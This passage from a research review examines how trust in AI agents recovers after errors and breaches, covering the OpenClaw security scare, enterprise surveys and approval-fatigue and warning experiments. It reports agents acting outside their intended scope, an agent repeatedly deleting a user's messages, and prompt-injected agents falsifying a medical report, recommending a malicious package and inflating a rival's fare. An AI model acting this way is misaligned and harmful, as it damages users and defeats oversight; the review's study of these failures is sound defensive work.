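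These shares don't show that explanations work better than apologies. Webb and colleagues took their last measurement after the robot had been helping again for some time, while Naderi and colleagues took theirs straight after the apology. Every student in the brick experiment received an apology, so some of the recovery might have happened without one. The apology improved students' impressions of the robot as friendly and communicative more than their belief in its competence. Some of the students who were most sceptical of robots said they would rather the robot fixed the problem than apologised.

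The firefighting robot also had an unusually good reason for refusing. It was helping someone in danger, so players who learned this had little cause to think worse of it. An agent that has deleted the wrong folder can explain how it happened, but the explanation may confirm that the agent is unreliable.

Later success helps even without an explanation, as the 51% recovery in the firefighting game suggests. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019), which used driving simulators, found that malfunctions lowered trust in automated driving, but that trust returned as people kept using the system. When the system was highly transparent, trust didn't dip after a malfunction. Telling people about a system's limits in advance may therefore prevent some of the loss of trust that an apology would later have to repair.

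Control over the outcome probably helps reliance recover too. Indiana University reports that people who could adjust how much they depended on an AI system were more satisfied and more willing to rely on it. In the OpenClaw study, 15 of the 20 students asked for better previews before the agent acted, and 13 asked for stronger confirmation prompts. But these findings are about willingness to use a system in general. To test whether control speeds recovery, researchers would need to let some people undo an agent's error, or cap the damage in advance, and compare how soon they and people without that control delegate again.

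Faster recovery isn't always desirable. Dzindolet and colleagues' explanation made people rely on a detector that didn't warrant it. Explanations are even riskier after prompt injection, because an attacker who controls the agent can also influence how it explains its behaviour. Users would be safer relying on a record that the agent can't edit, or on the vendor's investigation.

### From minutes in a laboratory to months of use

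The betting game took an average of just under seven minutes and the firefighting game about 20. Even Lee and Moray's participants worked with their plant for only three days. Dhuliawala and colleagues point out that people often use real systems in bursts, and that the gaps between uses might weaken strong feelings of trust or distrust. For example, a user annoyed by a bad booking may no longer be annoyed a week later.

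Participants in these experiments also had to keep encountering the system after it failed, so they had a chance to start relying on it again. Someone using an agent at home can delete it. Recovery could therefore be slower than in the laboratory for people who have a good alternative, and faster for employees whose managers expect them to keep using the agent.

In laboratory studies, people usually decide each time whether to rely on the system, such as by accepting an answer or choosing how much to bet. With an agent, people make much of that choice through its settings. A user who turns off auto-approve after an error may leave it off for months because they never think to turn it back on. A change in trust could also affect how closely people watch an agent without affecting its settings. In *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996), the more operators of a simulated process trusted the automation,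 the less they monitored it.

The experiments are most useful for predicting what happens after ordinary errors that people notice. They are less useful for prompt injection, which few of Li and colleagues' participants noticed. A run of harmless emails after an attack is also weak evidence of how the agent will handle the next malicious one. Someone who fully trusts a hijacked agent again after a few weeks without incident may be regaining trust too fast. People's behavior after real breaches is a better comparison for this case than the experiments are.

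Vendors could measure recovery from ordinary errors directly. They already record when users interrupt an agent and which actions users let it take without asking. With users' consent, a vendor could identify people who had just reversed an agent's serious mistake, such as deleting a folder, and track the permissions they give the agent over six months. It could compare them with similar users whose agents had made no such mistake. Asking both groups about their trust every month would show whether trust recovers as fast as reliance. The vendor would also need to count the people who left, or it would measure recovery only among those who chose to keep using the agent.

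## How people and organisations change after a security breach

People can learn less from a breach than from an ordinary error. A user whose agent books the wrong flight soon finds out and knows which agent to blame, but someone whose password leaks may find out years later, if at all. In November 2017 the image-sharing site Imgur announced that attackers had taken 1.7 million email addresses and passwords in 2014. It was one of nine breaches that Bhagavatula, Bauer and Kapadia (2020) studied in *(How) Do people change their passwords after a breach?* Other researchers showed people breaches that had exposed their data, and the participants hadn't known about 74% of them.

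Victims also struggle to connect a loss to its cause. If a thief opens a credit card in someone's name, any of several leaks could have supplied the details. Often the victim could not have prevented the loss. When a company's agent leaks customer records, the customers bear much of the harm, but only the company can change what the agent is allowed to read.

People might hardly react to a security breach, but a widely reported one can also frighten people who lost nothing. Field studies have found both.

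### Customers mostly return within months

Agarwal, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Transient Customer Response to Data Breaches of Their Information*, used transaction records from India to study a breach at a large online food delivery platform. Immediately after the breach, digital payments fell by about 9% relative to cash payments. Three months later, the gap had disappeared. The comparison with cash removes the effect of anything that changed both kinds of payment equally, such as a holiday when people order more food. In an earlier draft, they estimated the fall at between 4.6% and 7.5% and found the same recovery.

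The breach exposed names, email addresses and passwords but no payment details. Paying in cash therefore gave customers little protection against the leak, and going back to digital payments was probably reasonable. The calibration view is harder to reconcile with the even weaker effects of breaches at a bank and an online grocer, since a leak at a bank sounds more dangerous than one at a food delivery company. Customers may have been unconcerned, or may have found it too much trouble to change how they paid. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that people value the convenience of digital payment more than they fear its risks.

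According to Molitor, a hospitality company's revenue fell for about two months after it disclosed a breach of more than 380 million customer records, and then recovered. But revenue can recover even if the customers who were frightened away never return, because new customers can replace them.

To separate these possibilities, researchers have to follow individuals. *The effect of a data breach announcement on customer behavior* (Janakiraman, Lim and Rishika, 2018) compared a retailer's customers whose data had leaked with those whose data was safe. Spending fell significantly after the announcement, but Janakiraman and colleagues also argue that having several sales channels can reduce the damage. For example, a shopper who no longer trusts the card readers in a shop might still order from its website. If the website is safe, that is a calibrated response, because the shopper avoids the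 danger and can still buy from the retailer.

Turjeman and Feinberg (2024), in *When the Data Are Out*, studied a breach at a website for people seeking extramarital affairs. The breach was so large and widely publicised that they had no obvious group of unaffected users for comparison and proposed another way to estimate its effect. Users searched and sent messages less, and were notably more likely to delete their photos, according to Michigan News' *Data breaches* (2019). Deleting a photo doesn't remove the copy an attacker already has, but it limits what the next attacker can find. Married users and those with public profiles reacted more strongly, as we would expect if people were weighing what they had to lose.

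Attitudes can recover too. *Reactions by Actual Data Breach Victims over Time* compared people whose Facebook data went to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica with people whose data did not. Trust fell and feelings of violation rose, but these effects largely disappeared within six months, according to Walton College of Business' *Understanding Short-Term Shock and Long-Term Recovery After Data Breaches*. The study measured attitudes and intentions, but not whether people changed how they used Facebook.

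### Some changes last

Averages can hide the minority of customers who leave for good after a breach. Researchers writing in The Conversation found that a third of customers returned without changing their passwords, and more than half returned after making some changes. They also found that angry customers complained, while fearful ones were more likely to stay away. A company that listens mainly to complaints could therefore overlook the fearful customers, whom it is more likely to lose.

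People can also make a single, lasting change. After the breach at Equifax, a US credit-reporting company, some Americans froze their credit. A freeze stops lenders from seeing a person's credit report until that person lifts it, which makes it harder for a thief to borrow in their name. *Prior Fraud Exposure and Precautionary Credit Market* (2022) compared people who had already suffered identity theft with people whose data had leaked in an earlier breach at the health insurer Anthem. The identity-theft victims placed fewer new freezes than the Anthem group in the quarter when Equifax announced its breach, but more from the second quarter afterwards until the end of the study.

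One explanation is that people who have suffered a loss stay cautious for longer than people who have only received a warning. If so, a user who loses money to a hijacked agent might keep stricter settings for years, while many people who only read about it change nothing. But the two groups may also have differed before the breach. Some identity-theft victims probably had credit freezes in place already, which could explain why they placed fewer new ones at first.

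Breaches of health data can even lead patients to change providers, according to location-data research described in Public Citizen's *Study finds consumer medical data breaches can cause consumers to switch providers*. Changing a doctor or hospital is much more trouble than paying for dinner in cash, so some people will accept considerable inconvenience to avoid another leak.

### Many people don't take basic precautions

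Bhagavatula and colleagues recorded scrambled versions of the passwords that 249 people typed into their home computers between January 2017 and December 2018. Of these people, 63 had accounts on a site that announced a breach during the study. Only 21 changed their password on that site afterwards, eight of them within three months.

Even that may overstate how many people reacted, because some of the 13 who took longer than three months may just have been making a routine change. Participants made 3,041 password changes over the two years, on all kinds of sites. The more serious breach at Yahoo doesn't seem to have prompted much more action than the others, since Yahoo users made up 49 of the 63 people who could have changed a password and 18 of the 21 who did.

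Twelve of the 21 people chose a new password that was no stronger than the old one. The 21 also had an average of 30 other passwords similar to the one they replaced, which an attacker might be able to guess. Fourteen of them changed some of these within a month, but only four each on average. At two minutes a password, changing all 30 would take an hour, and Herley's argument about the effort that security advice demands helps explain why few people do it.

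The researchers didn't know who had received a notification, so we can't conclude that the other 42 people knew about the breach and ignored it. Participants weren't typical of the public, since many were students and over a quarter had jobs that involved programming, but their technical knowledge evidently didn't make them respond quickly.

Professionals can also be slow to adopt security fixes. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) examined how software projects adopt fixes for vulnerabilities in the packages they use from Maven, a repository of Java software. Of 1,677 cases in which a project adopted a fix, 85% came only after the vulnerability appeared in the US National Vulnerability Database, and half of those came more than 88 days after that date. The figures exclude projects with no recorded adoption, so the typical delay may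 be longer.

A vulnerability announcement is a warning, not a breach, and developers sometimes have good reasons to delay updating. An update can break other parts of a program, and a project may never use the vulnerable code. But people who depend on the software may be exposed while its developers decide.

### When fear leads to a riskier substitute

Someone who gives up a risky activity usually replaces it with something else, which may be more dangerous. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, airline passengers in the United States flew 20% fewer miles in October than a year earlier, 17% fewer in November and 12% fewer in December. Gigerenzer (2006), in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, argued that some people drove instead of flying and that many of them died as a result. He cites an estimate that driving 12 miles carries about the same risk of death as a nonstop flight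 from Boston to Los Angeles.

Gigerenzer estimated the deaths by taking the average number of fatal crashes for each calendar month from 1996 to 2000 and adding nine, because crashes had been running slightly above that average before the attacks. From October 2001 to September 2002, there were 1,505 more fatal crashes than this baseline. At 1.06 deaths per fatal crash, that is about 1,595 deaths, six times the number of passengers who died on the four hijacked planes. Fatal crashes then returned to their earlier level.

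Gigerenzer's evidence that people drove instead of flying comes from changes in the distance Americans drove, compared with the same months a year earlier.

| Period | All roads | Rural interstate highways |
|---|---|---|
| January to August 2001 | +0.9% | +1.0% |
| October to December 2001 | +2.8% | +5.2% |
| January to March 2002 | +3.1% | +3.7% |
| April to September 2002 | +2.9% | +2.2% |
| October 2002 to March 2003 | +0.5% | −0.2% |

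Rural interstates carry much of the country's long-distance traffic, so driving should have grown most there if people were replacing flights with car trips. It did until March 2002, but from April to September it grew less there than on roads as a whole. This makes the extra deaths in those months harder to attribute to fear of flying.

Critics also object that American driving grew by about 2.9% a year on average between 1970 and 2004, so growth across all roads in late 2001 was close to normal. That objection is weaker against the 5.2% rise on rural interstates. *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* raises the question of whether Gigerenzer committed the ecological fallacy in earlier work on the subject. This is the mistake of inferring what individuals did from totals for a group. National figures can't show that the people who died on the roads would otherwise have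 flown.

*9/11, Act II* (Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer, 2012) partly addressed this by comparing regions. The rise in road deaths varied widely between regions, and increases in driving best explained the variation. These are still group totals, but it is unlikely that an unrelated cause raised deaths most where driving also rose most. The size of the effect is much less certain. Using the trend from 2000 to 2001 as the baseline gives 1,018 extra road deaths in the last three months of 2001, about three times as many as Gigerenzer's method gives for those months.

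People who avoid one form of travel out of fear don't always switch to a more dangerous one. After bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people in March 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains for two months, but road traffic and fatal crashes also fell. Gigerenzer suggests this was because Spain had less of a car culture, better public transport and long experience of terrorism.

Whether fear of agents makes people safer depends on how they respond to it. An employee who stops using an agent and books travel by hand is probably at less risk of prompt injection, but one who switches to an unapproved agent on a home laptop probably isn't.

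### The OpenClaw scare

Security researchers filed 470 advisories (notices describing a vulnerability) for OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026, according to *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026). OpenClaw is the open-source agent that students used in the study by Pochampally and colleagues. The first 73 advisories came from a coordinated audit. Another 150 followed in the second half of February, while developers were still merging fixes for the earlier ones. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) counted 602 by 15 May. These counts depend on how many people were looking for vulnerabilities as well as how unsafe the software was.

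Users made matters worse by configuring OpenClaw badly. In March, Krebs on Security (2026) reported that many had exposed its administrative interface to the internet. OpenClaw was also the agent that kept deleting messages belonging to Meta's director of AI safety.

Adversa AI's *OpenClaw proved high-agency AI works* lists companies that banned OpenClaw on their corporate networks, starting with Naver, Kakao and Karrot in South Korea, followed by Meta in mid-February after an internal incident, and then Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Adversa AI, a security vendor, argues that companies need a security strategy instead of a ban. *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* (2026), an entry in the OECD's international database of AI incidents, attributes the bans to fears of privacy breaches and unpredictable behaviour. Goldman (2026) reported one expert's advice that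 the average user might also want to avoid OpenClaw.

Many people still adopted OpenClaw despite the security concerns. In March, 3DTested, citing Bloomberg, reported that companies, individuals and government bodies in China were racing to adopt it, even as the authorities barred state-run enterprises from using it. The Register's *Clouds rush to deliver OpenClaw-as-a-service offerings* reported that cloud companies were starting to rent it out as a service while the research firm Gartner was calling its cybersecurity risk "unacceptable".

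Installation counts also show no sign of a collapse. Adversa AI cites a researcher who found 42,665 instances exposed to the internet. *ASTELD* (2026), published in August, gives a reported figure of about 500,000 internet-facing instances, more than 15,000 of them directly exploitable. That would be almost a twelvefold increase if the two counts were comparable, but they may have used different methods and definitions of exposure. Some installations may also be running without anyone using them.

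Google search data in Franzen's *OpenClaw 2.0 is here* (2026) show that interest in OpenClaw fell substantially from a peak in March to the end of August. The peak came after the first company bans, so those bans evidently didn't stop interest from growing. Fear may have contributed to the later decline, but so may fading novelty or the arrival of competitors. In March, Perplexity was presenting its own agent as a more secure alternative, according to Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* (2026). People also search for products they are worried about, so alarm could account for part of the peak.

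There are no public before-and-after figures for how many people used OpenClaw or how much access they gave it, so we can't tell whether worried users left, kept the agent but took away its access to their email, or changed nothing.

Despite the bans, companies hadn't given up on agents. Axios reports that Meta had an in-house agent similar to OpenClaw, and Meta launched Muse in September. An in-house agent gives a company more control over fixes and permissions, but Meta still had a security incident in March.

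OpenClaw changed more visibly than its users did. Version 2.0, announced at the end of August, added stronger isolation from the rest of the computer, permissions based on a person's role, and better approval controls and records. Franzen notes that these protections may not be on by default, so an organisation may have to configure them to benefit from them. An October article in the Slovenian magazine Monitor, *OpenClaw z novo poslovno različico rešuje ugled izvirnega izdelka* (2026), described a new business version as an attempt to rescue the product's reputation after many IT departments had begun banning it. If the business version persuades those departments to lift their bans, the scare will have made delegation safer without reducing it.

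### What companies do after an agent oversteps

In August 2026, the research firm Enterprise Management Associates published a survey of 202 technology and security leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. According to *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026), agents had acted outside their intended scope at 65% of the organisations. These incidents had a measurable impact at 29% of the organisations, and about 36% caught the problem before it did material harm.

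The published results don't show whether the affected organisations then cut their agents' permissions. According to TechInformed, only 33% of all respondents took the strictest approach, giving new agents just the access their task required. That is about 66 organisations, compared with about 131 where an agent had overstepped. Even if all 66 were among the 131, about half of the affected organisations would not have been limiting new agents this way.

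Some of those organisations may have tightened access without going that far. Broad access may itself have caused the incidents, so a simple comparison of affected and unaffected organisations would be misleading. EMA would need to know what each agent could reach before the incident and six months after it.

Many leaders may see no need to cut their agents' access, since 94% in the same survey were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more than they needed. SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control* also reports that 8% would discover an out-of-scope action only at a scheduled review, and 4% only after it had caused measurable harm.

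Organisations that stop using an agent don't always cancel its access. Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* reports that 31% of agent pilots had been paused indefinitely or abandoned, and that many left behind active credentials. An attacker who found these might be able to use them unnoticed. TechInformed describes the 31% differently, as the share of respondents who said that most of their pilots that didn't reach production had been paused indefinitely or abandoned. If so, far fewer than 31% of all pilots may have stopped. Mascellino reports that security was a major factor in almost half of the stalled pilots, but Cequence, which sponsored the research, sells security for agents.

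Other surveys suggest that companies often restrict a particular agent but keep expanding their use of agents overall.

| Survey | Who sponsored or ran it | Problem reported | Reaction reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinch, 2,527 decision-makers | Sinch, which sells communications software | Customer data exposure was the leading reason for withdrawing an agent | 74% of enterprises had rolled back or shut down a customer-facing agent |
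| Economist Enterprise, more than 800 business decision-makers | Rubrik, which sells data security | 98% of organisations had a disruptive incident involving an agent | Organisations were deploying more agents anyway |
| Apono, cybersecurity professionals | Apono, which sells access management | Security and data concerns | 98% said projects had slowed, gained review steps or shrunk |

University of Georgia's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* describes a Sinch survey in which 81% of organisations with the most mature governance had withdrawn an agent, a higher share than in the survey overall. Good governance may help a company notice problems and act on them, or these companies may run more agents and so have more that can fail. In 16% of cases, the company rolled back an agent because it couldn't work out what had gone wrong.

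The surveys by Economist Enterprise (2026) and Apono can both be right, though they may seem to conflict, because a company can add a review step to one project while starting five others. The Apono figure, which 24x7 reports, also combines very different reactions. Adding a review might delay a team by a day, while narrowing a project could remove most of its value.

Reported incident rates depend heavily on what the survey asks. The Cloud Security Alliance found that 47% of its respondents had experienced a security incident involving an agent in the past year. About twice that share reported a "disruptive" incident to Economist Enterprise. A forecaster who used the higher figure as a measure of breaches would greatly overestimate how often companies have had a reason to fear attackers.

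The closest thing to before-and-after data comes from two VentureBeat surveys taken a month apart in the summer of 2026. In July, 75% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents let them make some production changes without human review, or were working towards it within a year. That figure fell to 56% in August (Plumb, 2026, *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls*). The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

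The two surveys used separate groups of volunteers. More of the August respondents had the final say on buying AI, but that doesn't explain the fall, which was even larger among those buyers, from 88% to 61%. The figures also combine companies that already allowed unreviewed changes (32% in August) with those building towards them (24%), so much of the drop could have come from companies that changed their plans without reducing any agent's autonomy.

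Plumb says the data don't establish a cause. Growing fear of attackers may be the cause, but respondents also had reason to doubt their tests. Among those whose organisations tested agents or other AI features before deployment, 61% had seen at least one of them pass its tests and then cause a failure that affected customers.

Companies seem to have kept their automated checks when they added human approval, because the share using OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% over the same month. Replacing the checks with human approval might have been a mistake, like a nervous flyer choosing to drive, since people caught far fewer dangerous commands than automated review did in Anthropic's experiment.

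## Does fear make people check agents more carefully?

Fear can make people check an agent more carefully, but the effect seems to be narrow and short-lived. Software practitioners say they check the riskiest requests most closely. But in experiments, most people have missed attacks and dangerous commands. Developers who know about security incidents also say they approve requests without a close look more often.

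### What people say they look at

Salerno and colleagues asked 107 practitioners about permissions. Of these, 76.6% said they check a request more carefully when it would let the agent write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected.

Most of them (81.3%) were also more willing to agree when the agent's access had clear boundaries. They were wary of letting an agent delete things or handle sensitive data, and more comfortable when it worked in an isolated environment. All of this is consistent with people weighing what could go wrong and whether they could undo it.

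One interviewee said that "horror stories" about agents had made them more cautious, which fits the calibration view. Another worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after the agent kept asking for similar things. A third of respondents (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues think the true share is probably higher because the figure is self-reported.

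People's accounts of how carefully they check agents aren't entirely consistent. While 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, and 20.6% said they approve by default. Deadlines also reduce checking. One interviewee with three hours to deliver a piece of work said they would only test what the agent produced, not read it, before shipping it.

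Wu and colleagues also found that developers treat some requests as riskier than others. The share of developers who often approved requests without close review was lowest (21%) for reading passwords and other sensitive files, and highest (36%) for using the internet, an outside service or a connected tool.

That ranking makes sense if the worry is an agent reading secrets, but less sense if the worry is prompt injection. Internet access can let hostile instructions in and private data out, so it deserves at least as much attention as a request to open a file. Developers may be guarding whatever looks sensitive and overlooking the internet access an attacker would use.

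### Developers who know about incidents

Most of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed were very or extremely concerned about leaked secrets (68%), excessive agent permissions (64%) and unsafe commands (62%). More concerned developers were more likely to take some privacy precautions, such as removing sensitive details from what they typed, but no more likely to use safeguards like restricting the agent's access.

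Wu and colleagues also asked developers whether they knew of any security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, such as an agent writing passwords directly into a program's code. Of the 147 who did, 103 (70%) often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 20 (43%) of the 46 who reported no such incident or concern.

The researchers express this difference as an odds ratio. The odds of a behaviour are the number of people who do it divided by the number who don't. The odds of approving without close review were 103 to 44, or about 2.3, among developers who knew of an incident, and 20 to 26, or about 0.8, among the others. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 3. Aware developers were only about 1.6 times as likely to approve without close review (70% compared with 43%), not three times.

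Heavier use of agents could explain both the awareness and the approvals, so Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long each developer had used agents. They also adjusted for whether developers had joined the survey through social media and referrals or through Prolific, a site that recruits paid participants. The odds ratio fell only slightly, to 2.76, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.32 to 5.78. If 43% of unaware developers approve without close review, this interval implies that between about 50% and 82% of otherwise similar aware developers do. It is therefore fairly clear that awareness is associated with more approval without close review, though the strength of the association is uncertain.

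The adjustment doesn't rule out heavier use as an explanation. Two developers may both use an agent every day, while one answers five permission prompts and the other answers 200. The second developer has more chances to see something go wrong and more reason to stop reading the prompts. Wu and colleagues didn't measure how many prompts each developer answered or how busy each one was.

Cause and effect could also run the other way, with careless approval making developers aware of worrying practices. A developer who approves freely is more likely to find a password in the agent's code or a file missing from a folder, and would then count as aware of such a practice. The survey questioned developers only once, so it can't show which came first.

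The 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure might injure someone or disrupt vital operations, said they skipped close review more often than other developers did for six of the seven types of action. On the calibration view, they should have reported skipping it less often. Approving without close review is sometimes reasonable, for instance when an agent runs the same harmless test for the twentieth time, but such shortcuts don't easily explain this difference.

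This evidence makes it hard to argue that awareness alone makes people check agents carefully, but it doesn't show that reading about an incident makes anyone careless.

### What warnings do

In the experiment by Li and colleagues, each participant completed three tasks with compromised agents and received one of three kinds of warning. Some saw a single notice at the start. Others saw an icon and a short warning beside every response. The rest got an alert that interrupted them when the agent's output was suspicious, and they had to acknowledge it before continuing.

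| Warning | Everyone | Technical experts | Other participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice at the start | 8.6% | 6.8% | 9.6% |
| Reminder with each response | 20.0% | 18.4% | 21.5% |
| Alert that interrupts | 25.0% | 22.2% | 26.5% |

These rates count people as noticing something wrong even if they were only "unsure" whether they had seen anything unusual. Among people who saw only the notice at the start, 2.7% correctly described the attack.

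Stronger warnings clearly helped. Only 24% of people registered the notice at the start, so it could hardly have made the rest more careful. But even with an alert that appeared at the right moment and required a response, three-quarters still noticed nothing. A real product would probably do worse, since it would first have to recognise suspicious output, and users would learn from each false alarm to dismiss the next one. Every task in the experiment contained an attack, so it didn't test how people respond to false alarms.

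Technical experts did slightly worse than other participants under every warning. When an agent recommended a malicious software package, none of the experts noticed, compared with 8.1% of the others. Li and colleagues suggest that experts concentrate on the quality of an agent's work and assume it is working honestly. The gaps could be due to chance, especially as only 29 experts saw the reminders and 21 saw the alerts, but there is no sign that expertise helped.

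It is unclear how precise any of these rates are, because Li and colleagues report two incompatible sets of group sizes. Their description of the method lists groups of 101, 103 and 99 people, but their results list groups of 183, 60 and 60.

People's general wariness made little difference to how many attacks they noticed. Participants who said beforehand that they often or always double-check AI output noticed 8.3% of attacks, and those who check less often noticed 8.2%. Experience made slightly more difference. People who had, or might have, come across problems with AI noticed 9.5% of attacks, compared with 5.0% for people who hadn't.

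Li and colleagues also argue that people knew which tasks were dangerous but failed to act on that knowledge. Participants rated the attack on a medical agent as the most severe, at 4.33 out of 5, but noticed only 7.3% of those attacks. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, in the sample questionnaire the researchers published, the question about severity comes after the task and discloses the manipulation. Participants could recognize that a falsified medical report is dangerous once they were told about it, even if they hadn't considered the danger while working.

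After the experiment, more than 90% of the participants who had noticed an attack after seeing the reminders or the alert said they would be more cautious with agents in future. Li and colleagues apply this figure to deceived users in general in their introduction, but their results limit it to this group. These participants had already shown that they could spot an attack, and they were stating an intention rather than changing how they used agents.

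Many people who missed an attack despite the stronger warnings trusted AI more afterward. One said the alert made them feel safer. A warning can evidently reassure people that someone else is watching for danger, which gives them less reason to watch for it themselves.

### Approval fatigue

Anthropic tested how well people read permission prompts by hiring 1,053 testers through a research company for what they thought was a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, so approving it did no harm.

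Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic's automated review blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89.0%). Testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the automated review missed, so adding a human approval to every automated check would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

People also did worse as the prompts accumulated. Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. By the earlier formula, a fall of that size more than triples how large the potential loss must be for review to be worthwhile. Automated review blocked the commands at the same rate throughout, so they don't seem to have become harder to recognise.

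This result matches what approval fatigue would produce, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been quick to approve from the start. The result still counts against the calibration view, which predicts that people will catch a dangerous request even at the fiftieth prompt.

The setting probably made the testers less careful than people are at work. The code wasn't theirs and they had nothing to lose if a command deleted it, so they had less reason to read the commands than someone whose own customer database is at stake. They also had no real danger to fear, so the experiment can't show how much fear would have helped them. In other ways the test was easy. The commands were clearly dangerous, while a hijacked agent's request may look routine, and people often try harder when they know they're being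 evaluated.

Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it published to justify making automated review the default. It was testing its own product, and the result depends heavily on which commands were tested, since automated review will do well on the kinds it was built to block. That casts more doubt on the 89% than on the 13.6%. The decline over a session is easier to believe because it matches what Salerno and colleagues' interviewees said about themselves.

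Weaker evidence from real use supports the same conclusion. Anthropic used a model to grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. But users chose which mode to work in, and those doing riskier work may have preferred to approve each step themselves.

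Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of its plans, and the form of the request may help explain the difference. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent will do for a whole task, so a user can compare it with what they wanted. A prompt typically concerns one command among dozens, often while the user is busy with something else. But the higher rejection rate doesn't show that people catch attacks in plans, because a user may reject a safe plan to get a different design.

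### Deciding in advance

If fatigue is the problem, people might do better to set rules before the agent starts, when they are thinking about the risks and no prompt is interrupting them. Yan tested this in August 2026 with the simulated day of email and travel. One group of 34 people approved or refused all 18 of the agent's actions. For another 44, a model let eight actions through and left the other ten for them to decide, including all seven overreaching ones. The remaining 35 wrote their four rules in advance, using allow, ask or never.

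The people who wrote rules had the weakest protection. They blocked 39.6% of the overreaching actions, while people who approved every step blocked 59.6% and people who had the model's help blocked 53.9%. After adjusting for the type and order of the actions, Yan put the gap between rules and step-by-step approval at 20.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap between rules and the model's help was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for testing several comparisons.

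Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left the decision until the agent prompted them. They chose "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, 133 did so because the participant approved them when the agent asked. The table shows the share of prompts that people approved for each overreaching action.

| Overreaching action | People who approved every step | People who wrote rules |
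|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 100% |
| Add $12 of travel insurance | 35% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 65% |
| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 74% |

People weighed the consequences to some extent. In both groups, they approved the phone call most often and the public post least often. But their judgements were coarse. People who approved every step were as willing to let the agent read their private messages as to let it spend $12 on insurance, even though they could probably afford to lose $12 and could not take back a message once the agent's provider had seen it.

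The groups' approval rates aren't directly comparable, because people who wrote a "never" rule for an action saw no prompts for it, which left more permissive people answering those prompts. This can't explain the whole gap, though. Overreaching actions went ahead 60% of the time for people who wrote rules and 40% of the time for people who approved every step, even when the count includes actions that "never" rules blocked automatically.

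Perhaps people approved more because writing the rules made them feel that they had already dealt with the danger, though Yan's experiment can't show the reason. The experiment does show that their earlier objections were weak. Before the task, Yan asked participants about similar actions, such as an assistant reading their private messages unasked. In 56 cases, someone who had answered "never" later faced a prompt about that kind of action, and in 24 of those cases they approved it.

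Yan recruited some of the rule-writing group later, without random assignment, to even out the numbers. Among the 94 people who were randomly assigned, the gap was slightly larger, at 25 points. No one in any group had real money or messages at risk, and people might write firmer rules for their own bank account.

Even the best group in Yan's experiment caught only six in ten overreaching actions, but that was far better than the 13.6% of dangerous commands caught in Anthropic's. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because overreach and dangerous commands are different things to catch. The conditions also favoured Yan's participants. They answered only 18 prompts, each of which gave the recipient or the amount in plain language. Supervising the agent was their whole job, whereas Anthropic's testers were also trying to write software.

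### When worry turns into scrutiny

Seeing an agent fail makes people check more carefully, at least for the next task. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed the automatic checks in two others. In the remaining two, the code passed the checks but had a hidden defect, which participants could find only by reading the code or testing it themselves.

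When a hidden defect came straight after a visible failure, participants caught it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they caught it in 1 of 11. A single success seems to have undone the effect of the failure. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the true drop could be much smaller. But across all the task orders, participants caught about 40% of hidden defects whether or not they had already seen a failure, which also suggests that the alarm didn't last.

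Learning about their own misses may have helped people more. After three tasks, participants saw how their finished code had performed. They then caught 51% of hidden defects in the second round, up from 28% in the first, although practice could account for some of that. Their confidence hardly changed. In 79% of the cases where they missed a defect, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so users' confidence is a poor guide to whether they have checked properly.

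These were ordinary errors, but the pattern is discouraging for prompt injection, because someone with a hijacked agent usually sees no failure and gets no results afterwards.

People check better when they look at what an agent has changed. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected diffs, which show changes to a file line by line, were less likely to approve four kinds of action without close review: reading secrets, accessing personal or confidential data, altering production settings, and running destructive commands. Conscientiousness is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because developers who reviewed code carefully in general were no more careful with approvals. A diff may help because it gives people something concrete to examine.

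How much effort checking takes also matters. In one of Li and colleagues' tasks, the agent put an odd spelling in a cover letter, which a reader can confirm in seconds. The share of people who noticed rose from 6.3% with the notice at the start to 40% with the interrupting alert. In another task, the agent added $10 to the price of a rival taxi service, and users would have had to look up the fare to check it. The alert raised the share who noticed only from 7.9% to 15% in that task.

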